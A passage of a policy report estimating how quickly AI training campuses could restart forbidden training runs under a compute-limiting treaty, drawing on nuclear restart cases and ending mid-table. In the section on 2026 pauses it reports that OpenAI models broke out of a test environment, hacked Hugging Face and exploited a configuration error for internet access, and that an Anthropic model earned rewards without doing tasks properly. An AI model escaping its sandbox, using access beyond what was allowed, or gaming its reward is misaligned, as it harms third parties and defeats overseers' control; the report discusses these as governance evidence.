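Libya also started from a weak position. It had bought its centrifuge technology from the same smuggling network that supplied North Korea. According to the IAEA's 2011 report, it had ordered 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride but reported receiving only three cylinders. It had not yet enriched uranium on any useful scale. The leaders who gave up the equipment lost power in 2011, so they had only about seven years to change their minds. Removing the equipment probably helped, but Libya had so little experience that it might not have got far even if it had kept it.

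### Iran since the strikes of 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors stopped work when the attacks began. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. In October, Iran, Russia and China declared the 2015 deal over.

Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, which adds that the stock of 60% uranium probably survived. The last IAEA estimate of that stock, for June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms. On the assumptions used above, that would be enough for about nine bombs if Iran could recover the material and had working centrifuges.

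Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but on 20 November Iran cancelled the arrangement for restoring wider access, according to the IAEA (2026). PBS NewsHour's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that by early 2026 satellite images showed activity at Natanz and Fordow that the agency could not explain without going there. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities.

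Access has hardly improved since then. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would eventually reach the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Iran and the United States. In September inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In October Grossi was still asking for access, this time at the Security Council (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

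Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but no inspector has ever seen it. According to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material. The strikes seem to have lengthened restoration time, perhaps greatly, but they also ended most of the monitoring that would reveal a restoration. If Iran were rebuilding today, other governments would depend on intelligence and satellites to find out.

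### Why the restarts were fast

Yongbyon and Fordow restarted quickly because the equipment was on site, people who had run it were still available, and there was material ready to process. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst quoted by Time, blamed North Korea's quick restarts on sensitive equipment that had stayed nearby, and argued that a future deal should remove it from the country.

Know-how mattered too. Hecker believed that North Korea could restore all three Yongbyon facilities without foreign parts or materials. Its engineers also found a way to run the reactor without its cooling tower, which no one could have predicted from an inventory of sealed equipment. An agreement can require machines to be stored or destroyed, but the skill to repair them lasts longer and is much harder to verify.

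Forbidding maintenance is an easier way to slow a restart. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) published an analysis in favour of a maintenance ban at Yongbyon because the site had restarted so quickly in 2003. Hecker also expected a restart to become harder the longer maintenance stopped. The evidence is mixed, because the fuel factory decayed during the first freeze but the reactor was running again within 11 weeks.

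Estimates for a whole site can also mislead. Hecker's careful estimate of six to 12 months covered all the facilities together, but the reprocessing plant came back far sooner and the reactor far later. The reprocessing plant was the one that mattered for plutonium, because used fuel rods were already available.

The short detection times are weaker evidence than they look, because none of these cases tests whether outsiders would quickly notice a reversal that a government tried to hide. In each successful restart the government announced what it was doing, and in most of them inspectors were present. A restart that stayed secret would not appear in this record.

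The evidence is only six cases from three countries. Three of the four restarts were at Yongbyon, and in three of the four, the sites' owners had kept nearly everything they needed. The two measures that lasted, at Arak and in Libya, applied to programmes that had never worked at scale. The cases support expecting restarts to take days to months when intact equipment stays on site, and treating announced plans to restart as credible. There are too few cases to estimate how much longer destruction or removal would hold back a country that had already mastered the technology and wanted it back.

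## How can breakout time be worked out for an AI campus?

Restarting the equipment is only the first part of a breakout. Iran's centrifuges, once running, would still have had to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and the owner of a restored AI campus would still have to train a model. The training time is the total computation required divided by the campus's computing speed, just as enrichment time is the total enrichment work required divided by the centrifuges' capacity.

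*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce, which governments could therefore regulate. It likens AI chips to uranium, but in a breakout calculation the chips are more like centrifuges, because training doesn't use them up.

| Iran's enrichment programme | AI campus |
|---|---|
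| Centrifuges | Accelerators |
| Separative work, in SWU | Training computation, in FLOP |
| SWU per centrifuge per year | Useful FLOP per accelerator per second |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Saved model weights |
| 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb | No agreed equivalent |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have trillions of them, and anyone with a copy of the weights has a copy of the model.

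The comparison with uranium enrichment fails in some ways. Physics fixes the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, so a figure from 2015 still holds, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls as researchers find better training methods. Nobody has established how much computation makes a model dangerous, so any breakout calculation has to assume a threshold. Inspectors can also identify uranium by its radiation, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that they could not apply such methods to computing.

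### The run-time formula

Run time = computation ÷ (number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can do in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful training. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, for each other or for repairs.

If each accelerator in the reference campus has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, and runs at 40% utilisation, it does 10^15 useful FLOP per second. All 432,000 together then do 4.32 × 10^20 FLOP per second, or 3.73 × 10^25 FLOP per day. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 13 days and a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP about 134 days. One 100-megawatt part has a tenth of the accelerators, so it needs about 134 days for the smaller run and 3.7 years for the larger.

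These results change in proportion to the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the two runs on the whole campus take 18 and 179 days, and at 50% they take 11 and 107. The peak speed is for 16-bit numbers. The same chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so a developer who could do most of the training in 8-bit arithmetic would finish in little more than half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, allows a rough check. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called its training the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days. With the speed and utilisation assumed above, 100,000 accelerators would do between 7.8 × 10^26 and 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Internazionale's *Perché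 addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates just under 10^27. The match is encouraging but may be circular, because outsiders often estimate a run's computation by multiplying chips by days, and OpenAI has not published a figure.

If the estimate is right, Astra took about twice as much computation as xAI's Grok 4. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI computing, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, contains a guess that a larger run than either, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This report uses two example runs, one the size of Grok 4's and one about five times the size of Astra's.

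Developers may reach the larger size soon. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that 400,000 GPUs will come online for the next round of training. Infobae calculates that they would fill about 5,556 racks and draw 1.2 gigawatts, which is close to the reference campus. Training on all of them for as long as Astra's run would use between 3.1 and 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

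Infobae's power figure is higher than the reference campus's because Infobae assumes 140 kilowatts per rack plus another 50% for cooling and other systems. With those assumptions, 1 gigawatt would support only about 343,000 accelerators, and the two runs would take 17 and 169 days.

### No agreed goal quantity

The choice of goal affects breakout time far more than chip speed or utilisation does. Proposals for AI agreements differ by a factor of a thousand over how large a training run to forbid, whereas analysts of Iran's programme differed by about a tenth over how much uranium makes a bomb. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight AI proposals and lists a strict limit on training computation for only four. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and the proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre at 10^27.

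The table gives run times for these limits and for some actual models. The last row is a guess for 2028 from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Example | Whole campus | One 100 MW part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Limit of Scher and colleagues | 39 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| 10^25 | Limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6.4 hours | 2.7 days |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) | 14 hours | 5.6 days |
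| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) | 13 days | 134 days |
| 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra (2026); limits of Miotti and Aguirre | 27 days | 268 days |
| 5 × 10^27 | Five times Astra | 134 days | 3.7 years |
| 2 × 10^28 | Forecast for 2028 | 1.5 years | 15 years |

If an agreement forbids runs above 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, run time is negligible and breakout time is essentially the time needed to restore the campus. A compliant 100-megawatt part would exceed even 10^25 FLOP in under three days, without any restoration. If the agreement is meant to prevent something several times larger than Astra, the run adds months in which other governments can act, even if the campus is restored overnight.

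Aguirre's proposal also limits processing speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. One 100-megawatt part of the reference campus has a peak speed of 1.08 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so a 100-megawatt cap would roughly match that limit. Miotti's speed limit is one-tenth of Aguirre's.

The formula covers only the final run. Developers also spend a lot of computation on experiments to learn which training methods work, as a researcher named You explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Skipping these experiments risks wasting the run, and an owner who had not done them before the breakout would need extra weeks or months. But experiments are much smaller than the final run, and an owner could do many of them on a compliant site, so it's safer to assume that the training recipe is ready on day 0.

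### Training before restoration ends

A campus can train only with accelerators that are installed, powered, cooled and connected to each other. At any moment, the share of the campus that can train is set by whichever of these four is least complete. If technicians have put back 80% of the racks by day 60 but cooling is running for only 55%, 55% of the campus can train.

Restoration time therefore depends on the slowest necessary component. If repairing the cooling takes 120 days, reinstalling racks takes 60 and reconnecting cables takes 30, and separate crews do all three at once, restoration takes 120 days. A rule that made the cables take 90 days instead of 30 would not delay restoration, while a rule that added 30 days to the cooling work would delay it by 30 days. When jobs must be done in sequence, such as powering the racks before testing the cables, their times add up.

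The owner can train on the working part of the campus in the meantime. Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips to a run already under way, though this takes engineering effort.

Suppose the reference campus starts at 10% of its capacity and rises evenly to 100% over 120 days. The work done by day t, counted in days of training at full capacity, is:

Work = 0.1 × t + 0.00375 × t² (up to day 120)

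The first term is the 10% that runs from the start. The second comes from the capacity technicians add, at 0.75 percentage points a day.

The smaller run needs 13.4 full-capacity days of work, which the campus completes on about day 48. The larger run needs 134. The campus completes 66 of these by day 120 and the remaining 68 by about day 188. If the owner finished restoring the campus before starting to train, the smaller run would end on day 133 and the larger on day 254.

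On day 48, less than half of the campus is back. Governments that waited for the site to look complete before acting would be ten weeks too late to stop the smaller run.

The owner gains more from starting early if capacity returns gradually. If the campus instead stayed at 10% until a single main transformer arrived on day 120 and then went straight to 100%, the smaller run would end on about day 121 and the larger on about day 242. Full restoration comes on the same date as in the gradual case, but the smaller run takes two and a half times as long. A missing component that the whole site shares therefore delays a breakout more than missing parts that technicians can replace rack by rack, even when both take 120 days to fix.

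The even rise is only an illustration and leaves out some losses. The developer has to pause and redistribute the work each time new accelerators join, and a cluster that keeps changing probably runs less efficiently than a stable one.

### Saved weights as a stock

During a long run, developers regularly save the weights as checkpoints, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of months. Checkpoints are the closest thing AI has to partly enriched uranium. If the owner in the example had finished half of the larger run when the cap took effect, the run would need 67 more days at full capacity and would end on day 121 of the restoration instead of day 188. With 90% finished, it would end on day 48.

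A checkpoint is much easier to hide than uranium. Inspectors could weigh Iran's 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and ship it abroad. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Resuming training requires additional files several times that size, which still fit on a handful of drives. Inspectors could watch an owner delete a checkpoint but could not prove that no other copy existed. Training from a checkpoint also doesn't use it up, since the owner can go back to the original file.

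An owner could even build the stock legally, because a facility cap limits how fast a site can compute but not how long a run may last. In 100 days of training, one 100-megawatt part would do as much work as the whole campus does in ten days at full capacity, which is three-quarters of the smaller run. If the owner then began the 120-day restoration, the run would end on about day 20 of that work instead of day 48. To prevent this, an agreement would also have to limit a run's total computation.

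Saved weights help less when the forbidden model differs from the saved one. A developer who wants a much larger model usually has to train it from scratch, so a finished model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP wouldn't necessarily save a tenth of the compute needed for a 5 × 10^27 FLOP run.

But an old model can also save more computation than was used to train it. Post-training, which follows the main phase of training, improves a model at tasks such as programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI took a smaller model, gave it as much post-training as it could, and reached the state of the art in August 2025 with less computation than it had used for GPT-4.5. A country with good saved weights might do something similar and not need a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

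Such a head start would justify the tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues set for further training of old models. The reference campus would reach that limit in about four minutes.

### Better algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress makes training about three times as efficient each year, with a range from two to six times. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by the same factor. For a model that would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train when the cap begins, the table shows how this changes the day training ends if capacity rises evenly over 120 days. Run times at full capacity are in brackets.

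| Breakout begins | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the cap begins | Day 188 (134 days) | Day 188 (134 days) | Day 188 (134 days) |
| One year later | Day 121 (67 days) | Day 97 (45 days) | Day 65 (22 days) |
| Two years later | Day 82 (33 days) | Day 51 (15 days) | Day 21 (4 days) |

After two years, the slowest and fastest rates of software progress give breakout times that differ by a factor of four. Software alone therefore produces a wider spread than the factor of about two in estimates for Iran's IR-1 centrifuges.

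If efficiency triples each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in 2.1 years. One compliant 100-megawatt part could then do in 134 days what would have taken the entire campus 134 days at the start, without the owner having to restore anything. The same drop takes 3.3 years if efficiency doubles each year and 1.3 years if it increases sixfold. A fixed cap on site size therefore becomes ineffective within a few years unless governments lower it or slow the research that produces these gains.

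For this reason, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research. They point out that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models they counted as near the frontier in late 2025, took only about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each is less than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Algorithms might improve more slowly under an agreement. Epoch AI's estimate reflects a period when developers had more computation for experiments every year, and a ban on large runs would reduce some of that growth. Restrictions on research would slow progress further if governments could enforce them. A twofold gain or less may then be a better guess than threefold, but nobody has seen how fast algorithms improve during a pause.

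If software does keep improving, an owner can do better by waiting to start. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who started one would be overtaken by someone who began later with better methods and chips. When efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the longest sensible run lasts 1 ÷ ln(g) years. Epoch AI's yearly growth factors, 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware, multiply to a g of 4.05, which gives a limit of 8.6 months.

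If hardware stays fixed and software efficiency triples each year, the longest training run worth doing on one 100-megawatt part of the campus is 11 months. A larger, forbidden run would take 44 months if the owner started it immediately. If the owner instead waited 15 months for better software and then trained for 11, an equally capable model would be ready in 26 months. Inspectors would have no forbidden run to find during the first 15 months.

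### A single campus and a whole country

A breakout estimate for one campus is an upper bound on the time the country needs. The government could use that campus alone, and any other computing it can add would shorten the run. For the same reason, analysts of Iran's programme counted the centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow together.

The additional computing can be very large. The reference campus has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI puts the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than the largest known site holds.

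Countries differ greatly in how much computing they could add. American companies control about 80% of the world's AI computing, according to a New York Times report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, and Google alone is thought to have four times as many AI chips as all Chinese companies combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is close to the capacity of one 100-megawatt part of the reference campus. A single-site figure could therefore overstate national breakout time by much more for an American campus than for a Chinese one, at least if the US government could make competing companies pool their chips.

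The owner of a capped campus could also shorten breakout time by renting computing from other companies, including abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the computing a developer uses is not the same as the computing it owns, because some developers mostly rent. If the owner rented as much capacity as the reference campus has and used it half as efficiently, the larger run would take 89 days instead of 134.

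Several sites can work on one training run. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. How much efficiency the sites would lose depends on the links between them. At half the normal efficiency, 20 compliant sites of 100 megawatts each would equal the reference campus. A country with that many could finish the larger run in 134 days without reversing anything.

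National capacity can also grow while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this growth and finds that, after two years of compliance, it cuts the time a lagging country would need to catch up from 12 months to 5.74 months.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that inspectors track chips instead of looking for secret data centres, partly because many sites could work together as one. They warn that even sites with around 5,000 chips might need monitoring. In one method they describe, a data centre accounts for how its chips have been used and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

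The accounting would have to be precise. On the assumptions used for the reference campus, the smaller run takes about 139 million accelerator-hours. A country with four million such accelerators has about 35 billion accelerator-hours a year, of which the smaller run would use 0.4% and the larger run 4%. If inspectors found 98.5% of the accelerators, the share that Plan A's planners think they could find, 60,000 would still be unaccounted for. Gathered at one site, those could finish the smaller run in about 96 days.

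## How fast could a grandfathered or converted campus resume large-scale training?

Grandfathering and conversion leave all 432,000 accelerators of the reference campus installed, powered, cooled and connected. To start a forbidden run, the owner only has to change the machines' workload, which takes hours or days. Breakout time is therefore almost entirely run time, about 13 days for the smaller example run and 134 days for the larger.

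### Switching to training

Large sites assign racks to jobs with a program called a scheduler. To switch the reference campus to training, operators would have to stop its current jobs, load the training software, copy in the saved weights and training data, and test the network.

Copying the files and training data is quick. If the files needed to resume a run total 30 terabytes and the site's storage delivers 100 gigabytes a second, loading them takes five minutes. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) at four bytes each is 120 terabytes, which would take under three hours to transfer over a line carrying 100 gigabits a second. These are assumed round figures, but even on a line a tenth as fast, the transfer would take only a little over a day.

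Restarting from a checkpoint is routine because hardware fails often at this scale. If one accelerator in five failed or lost its connection each year, the campus would have about 237 faults a day, or one every six minutes. A long run would make little progress unless its software recovered from most faults within minutes.

Developers also restart training runs on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February, during reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. In this kind of post-training, a scoring system rewards a model when it succeeds at tasks. Anthropic saw signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

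Testing the network would probably take longest, at least on a campus that had only been serving models. Serving makes little use of the links between distant racks, so faults could go unnoticed for months, but a training run across the whole campus needs nearly all of those links to work. However, the owner could test them in advance, since such tests are not training runs.

### Four versions of an exemption

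The table gives estimates for four sets of conditions. The restoration times are judgements based on the steps above, and each breakout time is the restoration time plus the run time.

| Condition | Restoration time | Breakout, smaller run | Breakout, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1 day | 13–14 days | 134–135 days |
| No added chips | Under 1 day | 13–14 days | 134–135 days |
| Monitored use | Up to 2 days | 13–15 days | 134–136 days |
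| Serving existing models only | 2–10 days | 15–23 days | 136–144 days |

An unconditional exemption hardly restrains the owner. If the agreement has a facility cap but no separate limit on training, any run at the exempt campus is legal and there is no breakout to measure. If there is a separate limit, the owner could start to break it within hours because its team would already be doing legal training runs. The owner could also keep building, and with another 6,000 racks, the larger run would take 67 days.

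A freeze on new chips prevents that growth but leaves the existing campus just as ready to train.

Under monitored use, the owner may still do some training while inspectors check that it stays within agreed limits. This can greatly shorten detection time but barely changes breakout time, because the staff, software and data for training all stay on site. Inspectors would also need a clear line between permitted and forbidden work, which is hard to draw. For example, under a rule Anthropic has set itself, it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using the model for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety research is exempt and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research.

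A campus converted to serving existing models takes longest to return to training, mainly because the owner may have to reinstall training software and repair links. Switching the whole campus back would also cut off the people who use its models, which would cost the owner revenue and might alert other governments. The owner could avoid a complete shutdown by switching only half the racks, and would then finish the smaller run in about 27 days.

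A converted campus can also contribute to training without being switched back. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning is inference, which a serving campus already does, because the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from them. The post estimates that a developer could use 95% of its computing for these attempts and 5% for updating the weights, perhaps with little loss of efficiency. In the post's scenario, the 5% runs in secret data centres, but if a facility cap were the only restriction, a compliant 100-megawatt site could do that part.

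A rule that allows only serving therefore has to specify which models the campus may serve and what happens to their output. The post argues that slowing the links between racks would not be enough, and suggests stronger checks, such as proof that declared serving accounts for more than 95% of the computation. Its author guesses that such checks would delay training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough, but nobody had demonstrated them to that standard when the post appeared.

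### Freezing power or computing capacity

A freeze could limit a campus's power use or its computing capacity. Power is simpler to measure, but newer chips do more computing per watt. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, one gigawatt supports about 714,000 of them. The reference campus also draws one gigawatt, but its newer chips give it the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. An owner who replaced H100s with those chips could therefore increase capacity by about 50% and still comply with a freeze on power.

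Replacement could continue for as long as the agreement lasted. The table shows how long the larger run would take if computing per watt grew 1.35-fold a year, the factor Epoch AI uses for hardware progress. "Better software" means that training also becomes three times as efficient each year.

| Years after the cap | Power freeze, same software | Power freeze, better software | Computing freeze, better software |
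|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 days | 134 days | 134 days |
| 1 | 99 days | 33 days | 45 days |
| 2 | 74 days | 8 days | 15 days |
| 3 | 54 days | 2 days | 5 days |

These figures assume the owner always has the latest chips. In practice, owners replace chips every few years, so capacity would rise in jumps. Under a computing freeze with unchanged software, the run would stay at 134 days.

The owner could also gain capacity under a power freeze by wasting less electricity. If better cooling cut the reference campus's overhead from 220 to 120 megawatts, the saving would power 769 more racks, an increase of 13%.

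A computing freeze closes these routes, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. Inspectors would have to identify every chip and add up the speeds. The agreement would need to specify which speed counts, because two chips with the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic can differ in 8-bit arithmetic. Even if two chips have identical peak speeds, the one with faster memory or network links may finish the run sooner because it spends less time waiting for data.

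A computing freeze can also leave spare infrastructure. If new chips were twice as fast for the same power, the owner could install only 216,000 of them. Half the site's power and cooling would then be idle and could support more chips if someone later filled the empty racks.

The agreement could instead allow owners to replace failed chips only with the same model, as the 2015 Iran deal did for centrifuges. This would work until manufacturers stopped making that model. Owners would then need either a stock of spares, which they might install all at once, or permission to use newer chips. A limit on total computing capacity works better for newer chips than a limit on the number of chips, since one new chip might match the capacity of several old ones.

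### What happened when companies paused training in 2026

Two AI companies stopped and resumed some of their training in 2026, and none of their accounts mentions dismantling hardware. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code "fairly quickly", then checked each workload before letting it resume.

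OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI calls the large run "planned" in one account and "previously paused" in the other, so it is unclear whether the run resumed from a checkpoint or started for the first time.

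OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Engineers had AI agents attack the company's defences and fixed the flaws they found. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

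Anthropic's narrower summer pause stopped reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while the company built an automatic monitor. By 31 August most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, for its next model. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and was not a response to an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym's blog post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and would make up for part of the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the pause if security was still inadequate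 in January.

The September pause is the best evidence here of how fast intact hardware can resume training. OpenAI needed at most 11 days and spent much of that time on testing and repairs that an owner breaking an agreement could skip. None of the accounts gives the time between the decision to resume and the first hour of training, so the pauses are consistent with a restart in hours or days but don't confirm it.

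Resuming training in breach of a treaty could take longer than resuming after these pauses, which lasted weeks. The teams stayed together and wanted to resume, and much other computing continued. After three years of serving old models, a campus might have lost its training specialists and have outdated software. The pauses also mainly affected reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's delay postponed a pretraining run that had not begun, so none of these cases shows whether a company could bring a whole gigawatt campus back to a single pretraining run.

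They also provide little evidence of how quickly inspectors would notice a restart. OpenAI did not announce its 1 October restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in* (2026). That 22-day delay is longer than the smaller run would take on the reference campus. But no agreement required OpenAI to report the restart or to admit inspectors who could have seen it.

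Outsiders also have to rely on the companies for the dates. Techtrenches.dev argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run or will see the run begin. The same post notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the delay more likely to be real, but outsiders still can't check when training resumes.

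### Whether the exemption is worth the risk

Grandfathering is cheap because it preserves the chips. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $31,000 for an H100. At that price per chip, the chips in the reference campus are worth more than $13 billion, and destroying nine-tenths of them would waste about $12 billion. Conversion also preserves the hardware, though the owner loses the income from training new models.

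An agreement that keeps expensive equipment in use should be easier to reach. Even Amodei, who wants governments and companies to slow AI development, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable". He would presumably object more to an order to scrap a campus than to a condition on its use.

A grandfathered campus also keeps its chips at a known address where inspectors can count them. Downsizing the reference campus by removing chips would send 388,800 accelerators to other places, and if inspectors lost track of 1% of them, about 3,900 would be missing. The advantage of grandfathering depends on the owner accepting inspections, so it is weak if the exemption is unconditional.

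Owners who expected an exemption would also have a reason to build quickly before the cap took effect. Negotiators would have to decide whether the exemption covered only working chips or also planned buildings. At a site like Project Rainier, where most of the planned buildings are unfinished, that decision could determine most of the site's final size.

The benefits would also be uneven, because American companies control most of the world's AI computing power. China would have reason to demand something in return for letting the United States keep much larger campuses.

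The most serious objection to an exemption is how little time other governments might have to respond. Under the first two conditions in the table, they would have less than two weeks to notice and stop the smaller run. They would at first have more than four months for the larger run, but with threefold yearly software progress, that would fall to about two weeks after two years, even under a computing freeze. An exemption is easiest to defend as a temporary measure in an agreement aimed only at very large runs.

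To keep the larger run at 134 days despite that progress, the agreement would have to cut the campus's computing allowance by two-thirds each year. After about 2.1 years, this gradual downsizing would leave the exempt reference campus with a tenth of its original capacity, the same as a compliant site.

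## How fast could a partitioned campus be rejoined?

Like conversion, partition leaves every accelerator installed, powered and cooled, but the owner has to repair the network before the whole campus can train as one machine. The repair could take minutes or months, depending on which links the partition cuts and what happens to the removed parts. Some of it may be unnecessary, because developers are learning to train one model on groups of accelerators with only slow links between them.

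### The layers of the fabric

Links get slower with distance. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack exchange data over a dedicated network inside the rack. *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft's description of its Fairwater data centres, gives that network's bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes a second. Between racks, each accelerator gets 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second.

Switches connect the racks. Each switch has a limited number of ports, so a large network needs additional tiers of switches to connect the first tier. Slides from the MVAPICH User Group, a meeting about supercomputer networks, show a conventional design in which 64-port switches connect 65,536 network cards in three tiers. Connecting 100,000 cards requires either a fourth tier or fewer links in the upper tiers.

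Each 100-megawatt part of the reference campus has 43,200 accelerators, which fit in a three-tier network. A fourth tier would join the ten parts. In the design on the slides, the top tier has one link for every network card. If the reference campus follows that pattern, with one card per accelerator, its top tier has 432,000 links and 6,750 switches. Partitioning the campus cuts this tier but leaves the three below it intact, so each part can still train models.

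Meta's gigawatt project, Prometheus, has a similar structure. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) presents three-tier networks for large AI clusters, and Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a further layer of switches that joins the networks of separate data centres and regions. That layer can carry 16 to 48 petabits a second between two regions, as much as 20,000 to 60,000 links of 800 gigabits a second.

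When the parts of a campus are in different buildings, the top-tier links run through fibre-optic cable between the buildings. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* describes a Meta design in which one building holds at most eight zones of up to 4,000 GPUs each, or 32,000 in all. Technicians would only have to cut the links between buildings to partition a campus built that way.

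Some newer networks are harder to divide. OpenAI explains that a switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits a second can instead serve 512 ports at 100 gigabits, so two tiers of switches can connect about 131,000 GPUs. According to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, OpenAI and Microsoft use this approach in their largest training clusters. Such a network is three times the size of a 100-megawatt part and has no separate tier joining one part to another. Every upper switch connects to every lower one, so splitting the network into three would cut two-thirds of the links between the tiers. Each part would keep only a third of its bandwidth unless technicians recabled it. Owners of such networks would have reason to argue for a higher cap.

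### Reconnecting 432,000 links

In the mildest form of partition, the operator uses the switches' software to turn off the top-tier ports. Everything stays plugged in, and a script could turn the ports back on in minutes. The operator would then need to test the links, but the whole campus could be training again within hours.

Unplugging the cables creates much more work, because people have to reconnect each one by hand. If a technician needs three minutes per link to find the right port, clean the connector, plug it in and check the signal, the 432,000 links take 21,600 hours of work. Two hundred technicians working ten hours a day, or 2,000 hours a day in total, would finish in about 11 days.

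Designers can save money by giving the top tier fewer links, but this causes congestion when all the parts communicate at once. With one-seventh as many top-tier links (about 61,700), the same crew would reconnect the fabric in just over a day and a half.

The three minutes, the crew size and the one-seventh ratio are all assumptions. The table shows how the result for the full 432,000 links changes with the first two.

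| Time per link | 50 technicians | 200 technicians | 1,000 technicians |
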